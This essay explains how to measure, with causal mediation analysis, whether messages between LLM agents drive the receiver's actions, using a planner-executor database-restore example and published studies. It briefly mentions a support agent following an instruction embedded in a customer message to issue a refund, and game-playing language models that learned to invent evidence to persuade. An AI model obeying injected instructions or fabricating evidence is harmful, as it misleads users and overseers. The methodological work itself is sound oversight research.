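# Measuring whether messages between AI agents mediate their behaviour

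## What would it mean for a message to mediate an agent's behaviour?

Many AI systems now divide a job between several agents, which are programs built on language models that write messages to each other and act on what they read. When an agent acts after receiving a message, the message may have caused the action, or both may follow from something the two agents share, such as the task. Mediation analysis, a part of causal inference widely used in psychology and epidemiology, estimates how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a variable that lies between them. Between agents, the cause is a feature of the task, the variable in between is the message, and the outcome is what the receiving agent does.

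Suppose a planner and an executor handle support tickets for a hosting company, and a customer asks the company to restore a database from a backup. The planner, the sender, reads the whole ticket and writes either "run now" or "check first" to the executor. Checking means confirming that the backup is complete before overwriting anything. The executor, the receiver, can't see the body of the ticket, but it can see the header, which shows whether the customer marked the request urgent. If the ticket is urgent, the planner writes "run now", and the executor restores the database without a check, the advice and the action agree. But the executor might have done the same because it saw the word "urgent" in the header, in which case the planner's message made no difference.

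The hosting company is invented, but Zhu (2026) built a close counterpart with real models in *SwarmSafe-Delta*. An upstream agent recommends either a prerequisite check or direct execution, and an executor picks one of three scripts: check and then execute, execute directly, or do nothing.

### What an LLM agent is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. An agent is such a model running in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three parts: the model plans and reasons, a harness turns the model's outputs into actions and the results back into inputs, and a scaffold gives the model access to particular tools. So "the executor restores the database" means that a model wrote a command and ordinary software carried it out. The planner's message is also text, and an experimenter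 can intercept it when software copies it into the executor's input.

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) defines the full planner-executor architecture as one in which workers also report back and the planner revises its plan until the result is good enough. The hosting example includes only one message and one action, to keep the causal structure small.

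At each step, an LLM computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. The same planner, given the same ticket twice, may write "run now" once and "check first" once. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them pick the likeliest token every time, because rounding in the arithmetic depends on how the server batches requests. A change of input therefore changes the odds of an action, and comparing one run before the change with one run after it provides very little evidence of its effect.

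### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The arrows are defined in terms of *interventions*. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Editing the header before the agents read it is an intervention, and so is replacing the planner's message on its way to the executor.

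Let $C$ stand for the task (which database, how large, under which company rules) and $x$ for the header, with $x=1$ for urgent and $x=0$ for routine. $M$ is the message and $Y$ the executor's action, with $Y=1$ when the executor restores the database without a check. The arrows are these:

- $x \to M$, because the planner's recommendation depends on the header;
- $M \to Y$, because the executor reads the message;
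- $x \to Y$, because the executor reads the header for itself;
- $C \to x$, $C \to M$ and $C \to Y$, because a large live database, say, attracts urgent tickets and also makes both agents more careful.

The message is the *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) gives the example of a drug that can cause headaches as a side effect. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease the drug is meant to treat.

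The task is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables move together even when neither affects the other. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a job-training example throughout, in which people with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Setting the header at random removes the arrow from $C$ to $x$. The arrows from $C$ to the message and to the action remain, so the message and action can still move together for reasons unrelated to the executor reading the message.

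If the planner and executor run on the same model, their shared training makes them react alike to the same features of the task. That training is the same for every ticket, so it cannot by itself make messages and actions vary together within one system. A shared harness can matter as well; *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model.

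The graph should also include *side channels*, which are routes from sender to receiver other than the message. Suppose the planner adds a line to a shared incident log whenever it reads an urgent ticket, and the executor opens that log before acting. Information about urgency then reaches the executor through the log. An experiment that swaps only the message will miss this route, and one that edits the planner's header will combine the route's effect with the message's. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, therefore require that an intervention change no path between the agents except the message.

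A *potential outcome* is the value a variable would take under a given intervention. In the job-training case, each person has two potential outcomes, employment with the programme and employment without it, and nobody can observe both for the same person. For the agents, $M(x)$ is the message the planner would write if its header were $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is what the executor would do if its header were $x$ and its message were $m$. $Y(x, m)$ makes sense even for messages the planner would never have written. An assumption called consistency connects these definitions to data. Under this assumption, if the header was in fact $x$ and the message was in fact $m$, the recorded action is $Y(x, m)$.

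The planner and the executor read separate copies of the header. We write $x_S$ for the copy the sender (the planner) reads and $x_R$ for the copy the receiver (the executor) reads. Normally they are equal. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) suggest imagining a similar split in studies of people, with one exposure that acts on the mediator and another responsible for everything else, although in real life the two always come together. With two agents, the split can actually be made, because the harness can give the planner an urgent header and the executor a routine one.

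Now some numbers, for a single kind of restore with everything else about the task the same. The planner writes "run now" on 20% of routine tickets and on 80% of urgent ones. The executor skips the check with these probabilities:

| Executor's header | Planner's message | Restores without a check |
|---|---|---|
| routine | "check first" | 10% |
| routine | "run now" | 50% |
| urgent | "check first" | 20% |
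| urgent | "run now" | 80% |

The executor therefore skips the check on 18% of routine tickets ($0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.50$) and 68% of urgent tickets ($0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.80$). Marking a ticket urgent raises the skip rate by 50 percentage points. This increase includes the effect of urgency through the planner's message and its effect through the executor's own header, but we cannot tell from the two overall rates how much each contributes.

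### Signalling, listening and mediation

One test is whether the message carries information about what the sender saw. The message in the example does: if urgent and routine tickets are equally common, a reader who sees only "run now" can infer an 80% chance that the ticket was urgent. Messages can fail this test even when the sender is accurate and honest. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents, one of which knows which connector a customer ordered and the other which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely connector types, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the connectors match, whichever type it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing by exchanging estimates, but they can tell whether the connectors match if they exchange the types.

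The receiver also responds to the message, since replacing "check first" with "run now" moves the executor from 10% to 50% under a routine header. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) named these two properties positive signalling and positive listening, and trained agents that had signalling without listening. A receiver can also get a complete message and still use it incorrectly. When Chu and Shen sent a reader a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 once they allowed it more reasoning.

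A message mediates an agent's behaviour only if the input influences the action through the message. This requires that the input affect the message and that the message affect the action. If a planner writes "check first" on every ticket and the executor always obeys, the message has a very large effect on the action, but urgency has no influence through it because urgency never changes what the planner writes. If the planner instead follows the header faithfully but the executor ignores its messages, someone reading them would learn a good deal about the tickets without learning anything about why the executor acts.

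A message mediates an agent's behaviour only if, in the same case, the input affects the message and the message affects the behaviour. Suppose half the tickets concern test databases and half concern live ones. For test databases, the planner writes "run now" if the ticket is urgent and "check first" if it is routine, but the executor always restores without checking, whatever the message. For live databases, the planner always writes "check first", and the executor does what the message says. Across all tickets, urgency raises the share of "run now" messages by 50 points, and switching the message from "check first" to "run now" raises the share of unchecked restores by 50 points. Multiplying the two gives an apparent effect of 25 points through the message, but the true effect is zero because no ticket has both links. Sorting the tickets by database type would expose the mistake here,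 but this kind of check is possible only when the relevant difference has been recorded. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) proposes the sharp null criterion, which requires a measure of mediation to be zero whenever no individual unit has an effect through the mediator.

Even within one ticket, the urgency header can affect the message, and the message can affect the action, without urgency affecting the action through the message. This is possible because a message has several parts. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) sorts the contents of agents' messages into answers, reasoning, verification, references to other agents and statements that nothing has changed. Urgency might make the planner add an apology for the delay without changing its recommendation, while the executor responds only to the recommendation. Philosophers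 call this a failure of transitivity. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, treating Billy on Monday causes the doctor to skip Tuesday's treatment, and skipping it keeps Billy alive because two doses would be fatal, but Monday's treatment is not a cause of Billy's being alive.

Conversely, a message with no overall effect may still have influenced behaviour, because its separate effects can cancel. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also reduces the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. Similarly, an urgent header could make the executor hastier and the planner more cautious in equal measure, so that the rate of unchecked restores stays the same.

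### Why the answer matters

A company that wants to supervise its agents may well start by reading their messages, since these are short and in plain language. How much this reveals depends on how much of the influence on the agents' behaviour passes through the messages. If a filter replaced every "run now" with "check first" in the example, unchecked restores would fall from 68% to 20% on urgent tickets and to 10% on routine ones. The remaining 10-point gap between urgent and routine tickets comes from the executor's own reading of the header, so reading the planner's messages would not reveal it.

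After a failure, someone has to decide what to repair. Shah describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision made in the step before. Asking a language model to find the responsible step from the transcript works badly; Shah puts the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, at about 14%. With two agents, it is similarly difficult to decide which one to repair. If an unchecked restore destroys a customer's data, rewriting the planner's instructions helps only to the extent that a different message would have made the executor check. In the example, the executor would still skip the check on one urgent ticket in five.

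Comparing a team with a single agent cannot show whether the messages justify adding a planner, because, as Zhu argues, a team also changes the roles, the number of model calls, what each agent reads and sometimes which tools it may use. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) controlled for one of these differences by letting a receiver revise its answer both with a message and without one. On medical exam questions, a small model whose first answer was wrong corrected it 80% of the time after reading the full reasoning of a sender that was right, compared with 7% without a message. When the receiver's first answer was right and the sender was wrong, the receiver kept its answer only 42% of the time, compared with 98% without a message. Estimated accuracy over the whole test changed only from 70.3% to 70.9%, so someone looking at that figure alone would have concluded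 that the messages had almost no effect.

Whether messages help can depend on the task and on which model writes them. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired a small executor with a much larger sender. Messages raised accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775 on a benchmark about finding the right code context, but lowered it from 0.889 to 0.653 on one about using tools. When the sender was the same size as the executor, messages lowered accuracy to 0.565 on the first benchmark and raised it to 0.917 on the second.

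Even when a message helps the receiver, a separate sender may not be worth having, because the receiver might do as well with messages it generates itself. Zhang and Emu studied agents that pass along internal representations instead of text. A 4-billion-parameter model was 5.17 points more accurate on grade-school maths problems when it received messages about the problem at hand than when it received messages about another problem. It was 2 points less accurate with the sender's messages than with messages it generated itself using the same amount of computation, but this difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

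## Why is agreement between messages and actions not enough?

Suppose the hosting company installs a new executor that ignores the planner's messages. Both agents can open a shared status file, which shows whether last night's backup finished cleanly. The file is in state 1 (clean) half the time and in state 0 the other half. The planner follows the file with probability 0.9, writing "run now" when the backup is clean and "check first" when it isn't. The executor also follows the file with probability 0.9, restoring without a check in state 1 and checking in state 0. The two agents make errors independently.

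Now take only the tickets on which the planner wrote "run now". The backup was clean on 90% of them, so the executor skips the check with probability

$$P(Y=1 \mid M=\text{run now}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

When the planner wrote "check first", the backup was clean only 10% of the time, and the same sum gives $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The logs would therefore show a gap of 64 percentage points between the two messages. Swapping the message changes the behaviour of the original executor, which does read its messages, by 40 points on routine tickets and 60 on urgent ones. So the executor that ignores the planner's messages appears to follow them more closely than the one that reads them.

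If the planner follows the file with probability $a$ and the executor with probability $b$, the gap is $(2a-1)(2b-1)$. If both probabilities were 0.99, the gap would be 96 points, so two agents that reliably follow the same file will agree almost perfectly without communicating. An analyst who knew about the file and had a record of its state could catch the mistake by looking only at tickets with a clean backup, because the executor skips the check on 90% of those whatever the planner wrote.

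Real traces contain similar cases. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a trace of a team solving a word problem about painting rooms. One agent read another agent's solution, which gave 49, and also answered 49. In another run with a smaller team, the same agent saw only the question and again answered 49. One rerun is not enough to estimate how often the agent would give this answer without the message, but it evidently did not need the message to reach it.

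### Shared training

Agents that run on the same model can agree for much the same reason. Their weights (the numbers learned in training) don't change from ticket to ticket, so within one system the task is still the confounder. In the calculation above, the file varies, while the two probabilities of 0.9 describe the agents.

Shared weights can also make the confounder harder to find. The calculation assumed independent slips, but two copies of one model may well misread the same files. Suppose one file in ten has a confusing entry, such as "completed with warnings", and both agents always misread it. Each agent still follows the file 90% of the time, but the action agrees with the message on every ticket. This is also true among tickets with a clean backup, so sorting by the state of the file no longer removes the gap. We would also have to sort by the wording, which few people would think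 to record.

Weights vary across different pairs of models, so they can confound the relationship between messages and actions. For example, an evaluator might pool the logs of two systems whose executors both ignore their messages. In the first system, a cautious model is both planner and executor. The planner writes "run now" on 20% of tickets, and the executor independently skips the check on 20%. In the second, a hasty model fills both roles, and both figures are 80%. Message and action are unrelated within each system, but in the pooled logs the executor skips the check after 68% of "run now" messages and 32% of "check first" messages. Choosing the executor's model independently of the planner's would prevent this.

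There is little direct evidence on how much shared training matters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, made 20 agents by combining four small open models with five prompt styles. They tested the agents on five benchmarks, with and without communication, and measured how strongly pairs tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. The estimated correlation was 0.35 for two agents with different models, different prompt styles and no communication. Sharing a model added 0.10, and sharing a prompt style added 0.01.

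The figure for a shared model is doubtful, because a shared model explains 0.00% of the variance in the same regression, which seems inconsistent with a coefficient of that size. The baseline of 0.35 is more informative. Models from four different developers tended to fail on the same questions even though they exchanged nothing, presumably because some questions are hard for all of them.

### When communication produces the agreement

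In the same regression, communication added more to the correlation than shared training did. It added 0.18 when the agents worked in a chain, each reading all the earlier answers, and 0.12 when they debated, each revising its answer after reading everyone else's. Here the messages probably influenced the agents, but the resulting agreement, which Huang and colleagues call false consensus, is poor evidence that the answer is right.

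Comparing each agent's answers to the same question with and without communication also showed that the chain did the most damage on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the chain, 32% of the agents that had been right alone gave wrong answers, while 9% of those that had been wrong gave right ones. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 points, because far more agents had been wrong alone than right.

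These rates overstate the messages' effect. In the study's hub-and-spoke arrangement, every agent except the hub answers without reading any messages, yet 23% of the agents that had been right on TruthfulQA were wrong the second time. Nearly all of that must come from sampling a new answer, so messages may account for only about 9 of the chain's 32 percentage points. Messages seem to have mattered more on grade-school maths problems. There, 55% of the agents that had been wrong became right in a debate, compared with 25% in the hub-and-spoke arrangement.

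The study aimed to estimate how likely a panel's majority answer is to be correct. Its method, CAGE-CAL, builds one graph of the dependence between agents from a run with communication and another from a run without it, then trains a neural network on both. If we pick one correct and one incorrect panel answer at random, CAGE-CAL gives the correct one the higher score about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the share of votes. Most of this improvement came from the graph of the run with communication. Adding the other graph raised the figure only from 81.3% to 81.9%, so the result only weakly supports the counterfactual comparison, though it does show that counting votes discards useful information.

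### Signalling without listening

Researchers studying emergent communication encountered spurious agreement years before LLM agents were common. The agents in these studies start with meaningless symbols and learn through trial and error whether to use them. Lowe and colleagues defined positive signalling as any statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message would change the receiver's behaviour compared with a blank message.

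Their experiments used matrix communication games, in which two agents see a table of the rewards each would get for every combination of actions. The agents exchange one symbol each, then act at the same time. In the main experiments, the researchers drew new random rewards every round so that neither agent could get used to the other's favourite action. They then measured the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action, which is zero when the two are unrelated. It was 0.20 with two actions per agent, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight. On this evidence, the agents had learned to announce their next actions.

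But the agents did not respond to each other's announcements. The researchers repeated the training, replacing each message with a random symbol before the partner received it. The agents could learn nothing from these symbols, yet the mutual information was 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60, about the same as before, and their average reward hardly changed.

The cause was the design of the neural network. Each agent computed its symbol and its action from the same hidden layers, which had learned to sort situations by the action they called for, so the symbol reflected that sorting. Even when the researchers did not train the part that chose the symbol, the mutual information was 0.17, 0.43 and 0.69. With separate networks for symbols and actions, it fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02. A planner and an executor on one model are in a loosely similar position, since the same weights produce both the message and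 the action. However, the two agents run separately and may read different inputs.

To test for listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). It fixes the situation, changes the message and records how the receiver's action probabilities respond. In the notation used here, for a task $c$ and an input $x$,

$$\mathrm{CIC}(c,x)=\sum_m P(m\mid x,c)\sum_y P(y\mid x,m,c)\,\log\frac{P(y\mid x,m,c)}{P(y\mid x,c)}.$$

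Here $P(m\mid x,c)$ is how often the sender would write $m$, and $P(y\mid x,m,c)$ is the probability that the receiver does $y$ when the experimenter sets the message to $m$. The denominator $P(y\mid x,c)$ averages this probability over the sender's messages. If no message makes a difference, the ratio is always 1 and the CIC is zero. The final score is the average over many tasks. Each comparison stays within one task, so a common cause such as the status file cannot vary and create a false effect.

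The original executor has a CIC of 0.18 bits on urgent tickets and 0.10 bits on routine ones. The executor that follows the shared file has a CIC of exactly zero, although the mutual information between message and action in its logs is 0.32 bits. The agents in the matrix games also had a CIC close to zero. The minimum for the published scores is the logarithm of the number of symbols, not zero. In the smallest game, the average score was 1.408 and the minimum was 1.386. In the largest game, the average equalled the minimum to three decimal places.

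Instantaneous coordination, an older measure, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's next action, taken across all episodes. Lowe and colleagues found that it can miss listening completely. If one agent truthfully announces its action and the other always picks the best reply, the message may determine the second agent's action in every round. But the best reply depends on that round's rewards, so over many random rounds each announcement is followed by each action equally often, and the measure is zero. They still list a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening. The shared file is a counterexample, because the executor scores 0.32 bits without reading anything.

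The CIC is zero when the planner always writes the same thing on a given ticket, even if the executor would have followed a different message. It also cannot distinguish an executor that follows advice from one that reliably does the opposite. Most importantly for mediation, it holds the header fixed, so it measures whether the message influences the executor, but not how much of the effect of urgency reaches the executor through the message.

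### Influence as a reward

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) developed a closely related measure and used it to train agents. After each message, the sender received a reward equal to the inner sum in the formula above, computed for the message it actually sent and added up over all listeners. The tests used two apple-gathering games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. For most of training, agents with this reward collected more apples as a group than agents trained on the games' own rewards. In one game, the best results came from training the message-writing part of each agent on influence alone.

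Influence was rare even among these agents, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Averaging over a long run could therefore make a few decisive messages look negligible. Jaques and colleagues also found that agents more influenced by messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games, and took this as evidence that the messages were useful. This argument again relies on agreement, because the correlations come from 100 training runs with different settings, and good settings could plausibly have made agents better both at responding to messages and at gathering apples.

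Computing a message's influence correctly requires holding fixed everything else that affects the receiver. For Jaques and colleagues, this included the receiver's internal memory as well as what it could see, because earlier events affect both agents. They could do this because they had built every network and could store all of its inputs. For an LLM agent, the corresponding record is the entire text in its context when it acts, and the state of any tools it can use.

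An agent in one of these games also communicated without a message channel. It moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could infer from its movements that there was an apple outside the second agent's field of view. An experiment that intercepted only explicit messages would have missed this.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models playing a version of the party game *Among Us*, in which crewmates talk and then vote on who the imposter is. The researchers asked each crewmate before and after every message whom it would vote for. The speaker's reward was the increase in the total probability that the crewmates gave to the real imposter. Unlike the earlier reward, this one counts only influence towards the correct vote. The complete method doubled the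 win rate of ordinary reinforcement learning, but most of the gain came from training the crewmates to identify the imposter, and rewarding messages added relatively little. The crewmates also learned to invent evidence when that was most convincing, so a message can have a large effect without containing true information.

Work from 2026 uses the older concepts to audit LLM agents. Zhang and Emu apply signalling, listening and the CIC to agents that exchange internal representations, and compute the CIC by comparing the message for the current question with one for another question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* similarly separates whether agents select and send the relevant evidence in text from whether recipients use it correctly.

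In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to each other's messages, but did not alter the messages. Pairs of agents exchanged lists of ten numbers, then played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each combination of model, game and assigned personalities, the researchers checked whether the receiver's choice was associated with the most common number it had received. In single-round games, they found a significant association in 21 of 60 combinations when the agents were told to send each other a message, and in 23 of 57 when they were told only to write random numbers. They found none in 53 combinations when a computer program supplied the random numbers. Chance alone would produce about three significant associations in each group.

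This is better evidence than an association in ordinary logs. Within one combination the prompt never changes, so differences in the task cannot confound the result, and the messages differ between runs only because of sampling. But confounding is still possible. The second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's, and both agents saw the whole exchange before choosing, so the first agent's own numbers could have affected both the reply it received and the choice it made.

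### Removing the channel

An alternative is to test whether agents do worse without messages, but Lowe and colleagues warn against removing messages from agents that have already been trained. Their reason is that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the agents may do worse with a blank in place of a message even if the message contained nothing useful. They recommend instead training a second set of agents without a communication channel from the beginning. But those agents may reach the same reward by settling on a convention, which would hide the first set's reliance on messages.

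Sarkar and colleagues found a convention of this kind. When they trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted out whoever had spoken. They won nearly every game. Their votes depended on who had spoken, regardless of what the imposter said. Keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training stopped this.

Adding a channel can also change behaviour when the channel carries only noise. In Buscemi and colleagues' study, two Mistral Large agents with cooperative personalities cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma 59% of the time when they received computer-generated random numbers, compared with 95% in the other conditions. Comparing play with and without that channel would suggest that the messages influenced the agents, but their choices did not detectably depend on which numbers they received.

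Researchers can also miss an effect of messages if they only compare accuracy with and without them. In the study by Zhang and Emu, the model that gained 5.17 points from messages about the right maths problem rather than another problem was still 1 point less accurate with them than with no messages. The gain was offset by a loss of 6.17 points, which occurred even when the messages were about another problem.

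A theoretical result also bears on Zhu's objection that a team and a single agent may differ in what they read. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that a network of agents that receives no new outside information cannot do better, on average, than one ideal decision maker that sees everything the network sees. The agents compute each message from evidence they already have, perhaps with some randomness, so it cannot add information about the right answer. Planners, workers and reviewers that run on one model and read the same documents are close to this case. They are also the agents we would expect to agree most without influencing each other.

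Planners may still be useful despite the theorem, because real models are not ideal decision makers and may do better when another agent has already worked through the evidence. But the theorem does mean that a team's advantage may come from an extra search tool or a longer context rather than from its messages. Ao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing designs only when the outside information and the capacity of the final message are the same. In one of their tests, a single agent correctly answered 24.3% of questions about fictional entities without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one.

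Another experiment used chains of agents in which only the first agent saw a multiple-choice question and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy was 90.7% for a single agent, 41.2% for a chain of two, 43.5% for three and 22.5% for five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompts may explain much of the drop. In the chain of three, the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it, and the second could see the answer options only if the analysis repeated them. On a subset of 50 questions, three-agent chains scored 58.1% when they passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each option. Even in the least accurate chains, the question could influence the last agent's answer only through the messages, because that agent had no other information about the question.

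## What do natural direct and indirect effects measure?

The hosting company's executor can see the ticket's header, whereas the last agent in such a chain has no information of its own. Urgency can therefore affect the executor's behaviour by two routes. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, posed the problem of separating such routes in epidemiology, where an exposure may cause disease both directly and through an intermediate variable. In 2001, Pearl gave general definitions of direct and indirect effects that apply even when the effects of the two routes do not simply add up.

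To measure the direct effect, we hold the message fixed, change the executor's header and see how its behaviour changes. The result may depend on which message we hold fixed. The indirect effect is harder to measure because we would have to block the direct route from header to action, and that route contains no variable we could hold constant. Pearl solved both problems by using the message that the planner would have written under a particular header.

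$Y(x, M(x'))$ is what the executor would do if its own header were $x$ and it received the message the planner would write under header $x'$. When $x$ and $x'$ are equal, the system is running as usual. When they differ, the executor gets a message written for the other kind of ticket. The harness can produce these mixed cases by splitting the header as before, as long as no side channel carries the planner's copy of the header to the executor.

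### Four combinations of headers

Suppose the customer's database is larger than the one in the original example, which makes both agents a little more careful. The planner writes "run now" on 10% of routine tickets and 80% of urgent ones. The executor restores without a check with these probabilities:

| Executor's header | Message "check first" | Message "run now" |
|---|---|---|
| routine | 5% | 45% |
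| urgent | 15% | 75% |

To find the average of $Y(x, M(x'))$, written $E[Y(x, M(x'))]$, we take the executor's row for header $x$ and weight its two entries by how often the planner writes each message under header $x'$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(0,M(0))] &= 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.09\\
E[Y(1,M(0))] &= 0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.21\\
E[Y(0,M(1))] &= 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.37\\
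E[Y(1,M(1))] &= 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.63
\end{aligned}
$$

These sums assume that, for a given task, the planner's choice of message tells us nothing about how the executor would respond to either message. Arranged by who reads what, the four averages are:

| | Planner reads "routine" | Planner reads "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Executor reads "routine" | 9% | 37% |
| Executor reads "urgent" | 21% | 63% |

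If a planner samples its words, the other header would have produced a distribution of messages rather than one particular message. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (Lok, 2015) defines effects for a similar situation. An intervention gives the mediator the distribution it would have had under the other condition, but does not match each individual's own value. Under the assumption just made, these effects have the same averages as the natural ones. Lok's main concern was that researchers often have no clear way to set a mediator. For example, there are many ways to bring a person's body mass index to 25, and each may affect health differently. A message is easier to set because it is text.

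### Two ways to split the total effect

The total effect of urgency is the change in the outcome when both agents' headers go from routine to urgent. Here it is $0.63 - 0.09 = 0.54$, or 54 percentage points. We can split it by changing the headers one at a time, in either order.

If the executor's header changes first, the rate of unchecked restores goes from 9% to 21% and then to 63%:

$$
\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{pure direct effect: } 0.12} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(1,M(0))]}_{\text{total indirect effect: } 0.42}
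$$

The pure direct effect is the change caused by switching the executor's header to "urgent" while keeping the messages from a routine ticket. The total indirect effect is the further change caused by replacing those messages with the ones from an urgent ticket, while the header stays "urgent".

If the planner's header changes first, the rate goes from 9% to 37% and then to 63%:

$$
\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{E[Y(0,M(1))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{pure indirect effect: } 0.28} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(0,M(1))]}_{\text{total direct effect: } 0.26}
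$$

Now the messages change while the executor still reads "routine", and the executor's header changes afterwards.

The terms "pure" and "total" come from Robins and Greenland. An effect is pure if the other route is still in its routine state, and total if that route has already switched. Nguyen and colleagues avoid these labels because a "total direct effect" is easy to confuse with the total effect, of which it is only a part.

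Researchers also use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities, which is a more serious source of confusion. Pearl uses "natural direct effect" (NDE) and "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the two pure effects, 12 and 28 points in the example. *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) instead pairs the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect, 42 points in the example, so that the two add up to the total effect. Readers of a published study therefore need to check which quantity its natural indirect effect is.

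In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, Pearl (2014) objects to defining the indirect effect as what remains after subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. This remainder, called the total indirect effect, is the pure indirect effect of the reverse change with its sign switched. To measure it, we start from an urgent ticket, where the rate is 63%, and replace the messages with those for a routine ticket, which lowers the rate by 42 points to 21%. The pure direct effect starts from a routine ticket and makes the executor's header urgent. Pearl argues that the two numbers are hard to compare because they describe changes in opposite directions. The pure direct effect of 12 points and the pure indirect effect of 28 points both start from a routine ticket, but they add up to 40 points, which is less than the total effect of 54.

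### What interaction adds

The other 14 points come from an interaction between header and message. Changing the message from "check first" to "run now" raises the rate of unchecked restores by 40 points if the executor's header is routine and by 60 points if it is urgent. The message therefore has 20 points more effect under an urgent header. Urgency raises the share of "run now" messages by 70 points, so the interaction contributes $0.7 \times 0.20 = 0.14$. The four averages give the same answer:

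$$0.63 - 0.37 - 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.14.$$

These 14 points appear only when the executor's header and the messages both change, so counting them as direct or indirect is a matter of convention. They count as part of the indirect effect if we change the executor's header first, and as part of the direct effect if we change the planner's first. Adding the two total effects would count them twice and give 68.

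The choice matters most when the interaction is strong. Suppose the planner writes "run now" on every urgent ticket and on no routine ones, and the executor skips the check only if its header is urgent *and* the planner advises running. Both pure effects are then zero, although urgency raises the rate of skipped checks from 0% to 100%. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of this from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body, and neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone.

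Now suppose instead that *either* an urgent header or a "run now" message is enough for the executor to skip the check. This could easily happen if the planner's message repeats a deadline that the executor can read for itself. Each pure effect is then 100 points, and each total one is zero. In percentage points, the three executors compare as follows:

| | Original executor | Both needed | Either enough |
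|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | 12 | 0 | 100 |
| Total indirect effect | 42 | 100 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 28 | 0 | 100 |
| Total direct effect | 26 | 100 | 0 |
| Interaction | 14 | 100 | −100 |

The second and third executors each respond to the header in exactly the same way as to the message. But an evaluator who computed only the first two rows would conclude that messages carry the whole effect for the second executor and none of it for the third. This difference comes from the order in which the evaluator changed the header and the message.

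Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the two splits agree if the exposure and the mediator do not interact on the additive scale, where effects are differences. On other scales, the same executor may show a different interaction or almost none. Urgency adds 10 points to the original executor's rate under "check first" and 30 under "run now". On the ratio scale the interaction has the opposite sign, because urgency triples the rate under "check first" but multiplies it by only 1.67 under "run now". Urgency multiplies the odds (the probability of skipping the check divided by the probability of making it) by 3.35 under "check first" and 3.67 under "run now", so there is almost no interaction on the odds scale.

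The 14-point interaction is poor evidence that the executor treats "run now" differently when it knows the ticket is urgent. If urgency multiplied the odds by 3.35 under both messages, as in a logistic regression with no interaction term, the interaction would still be about 13 percentage points.

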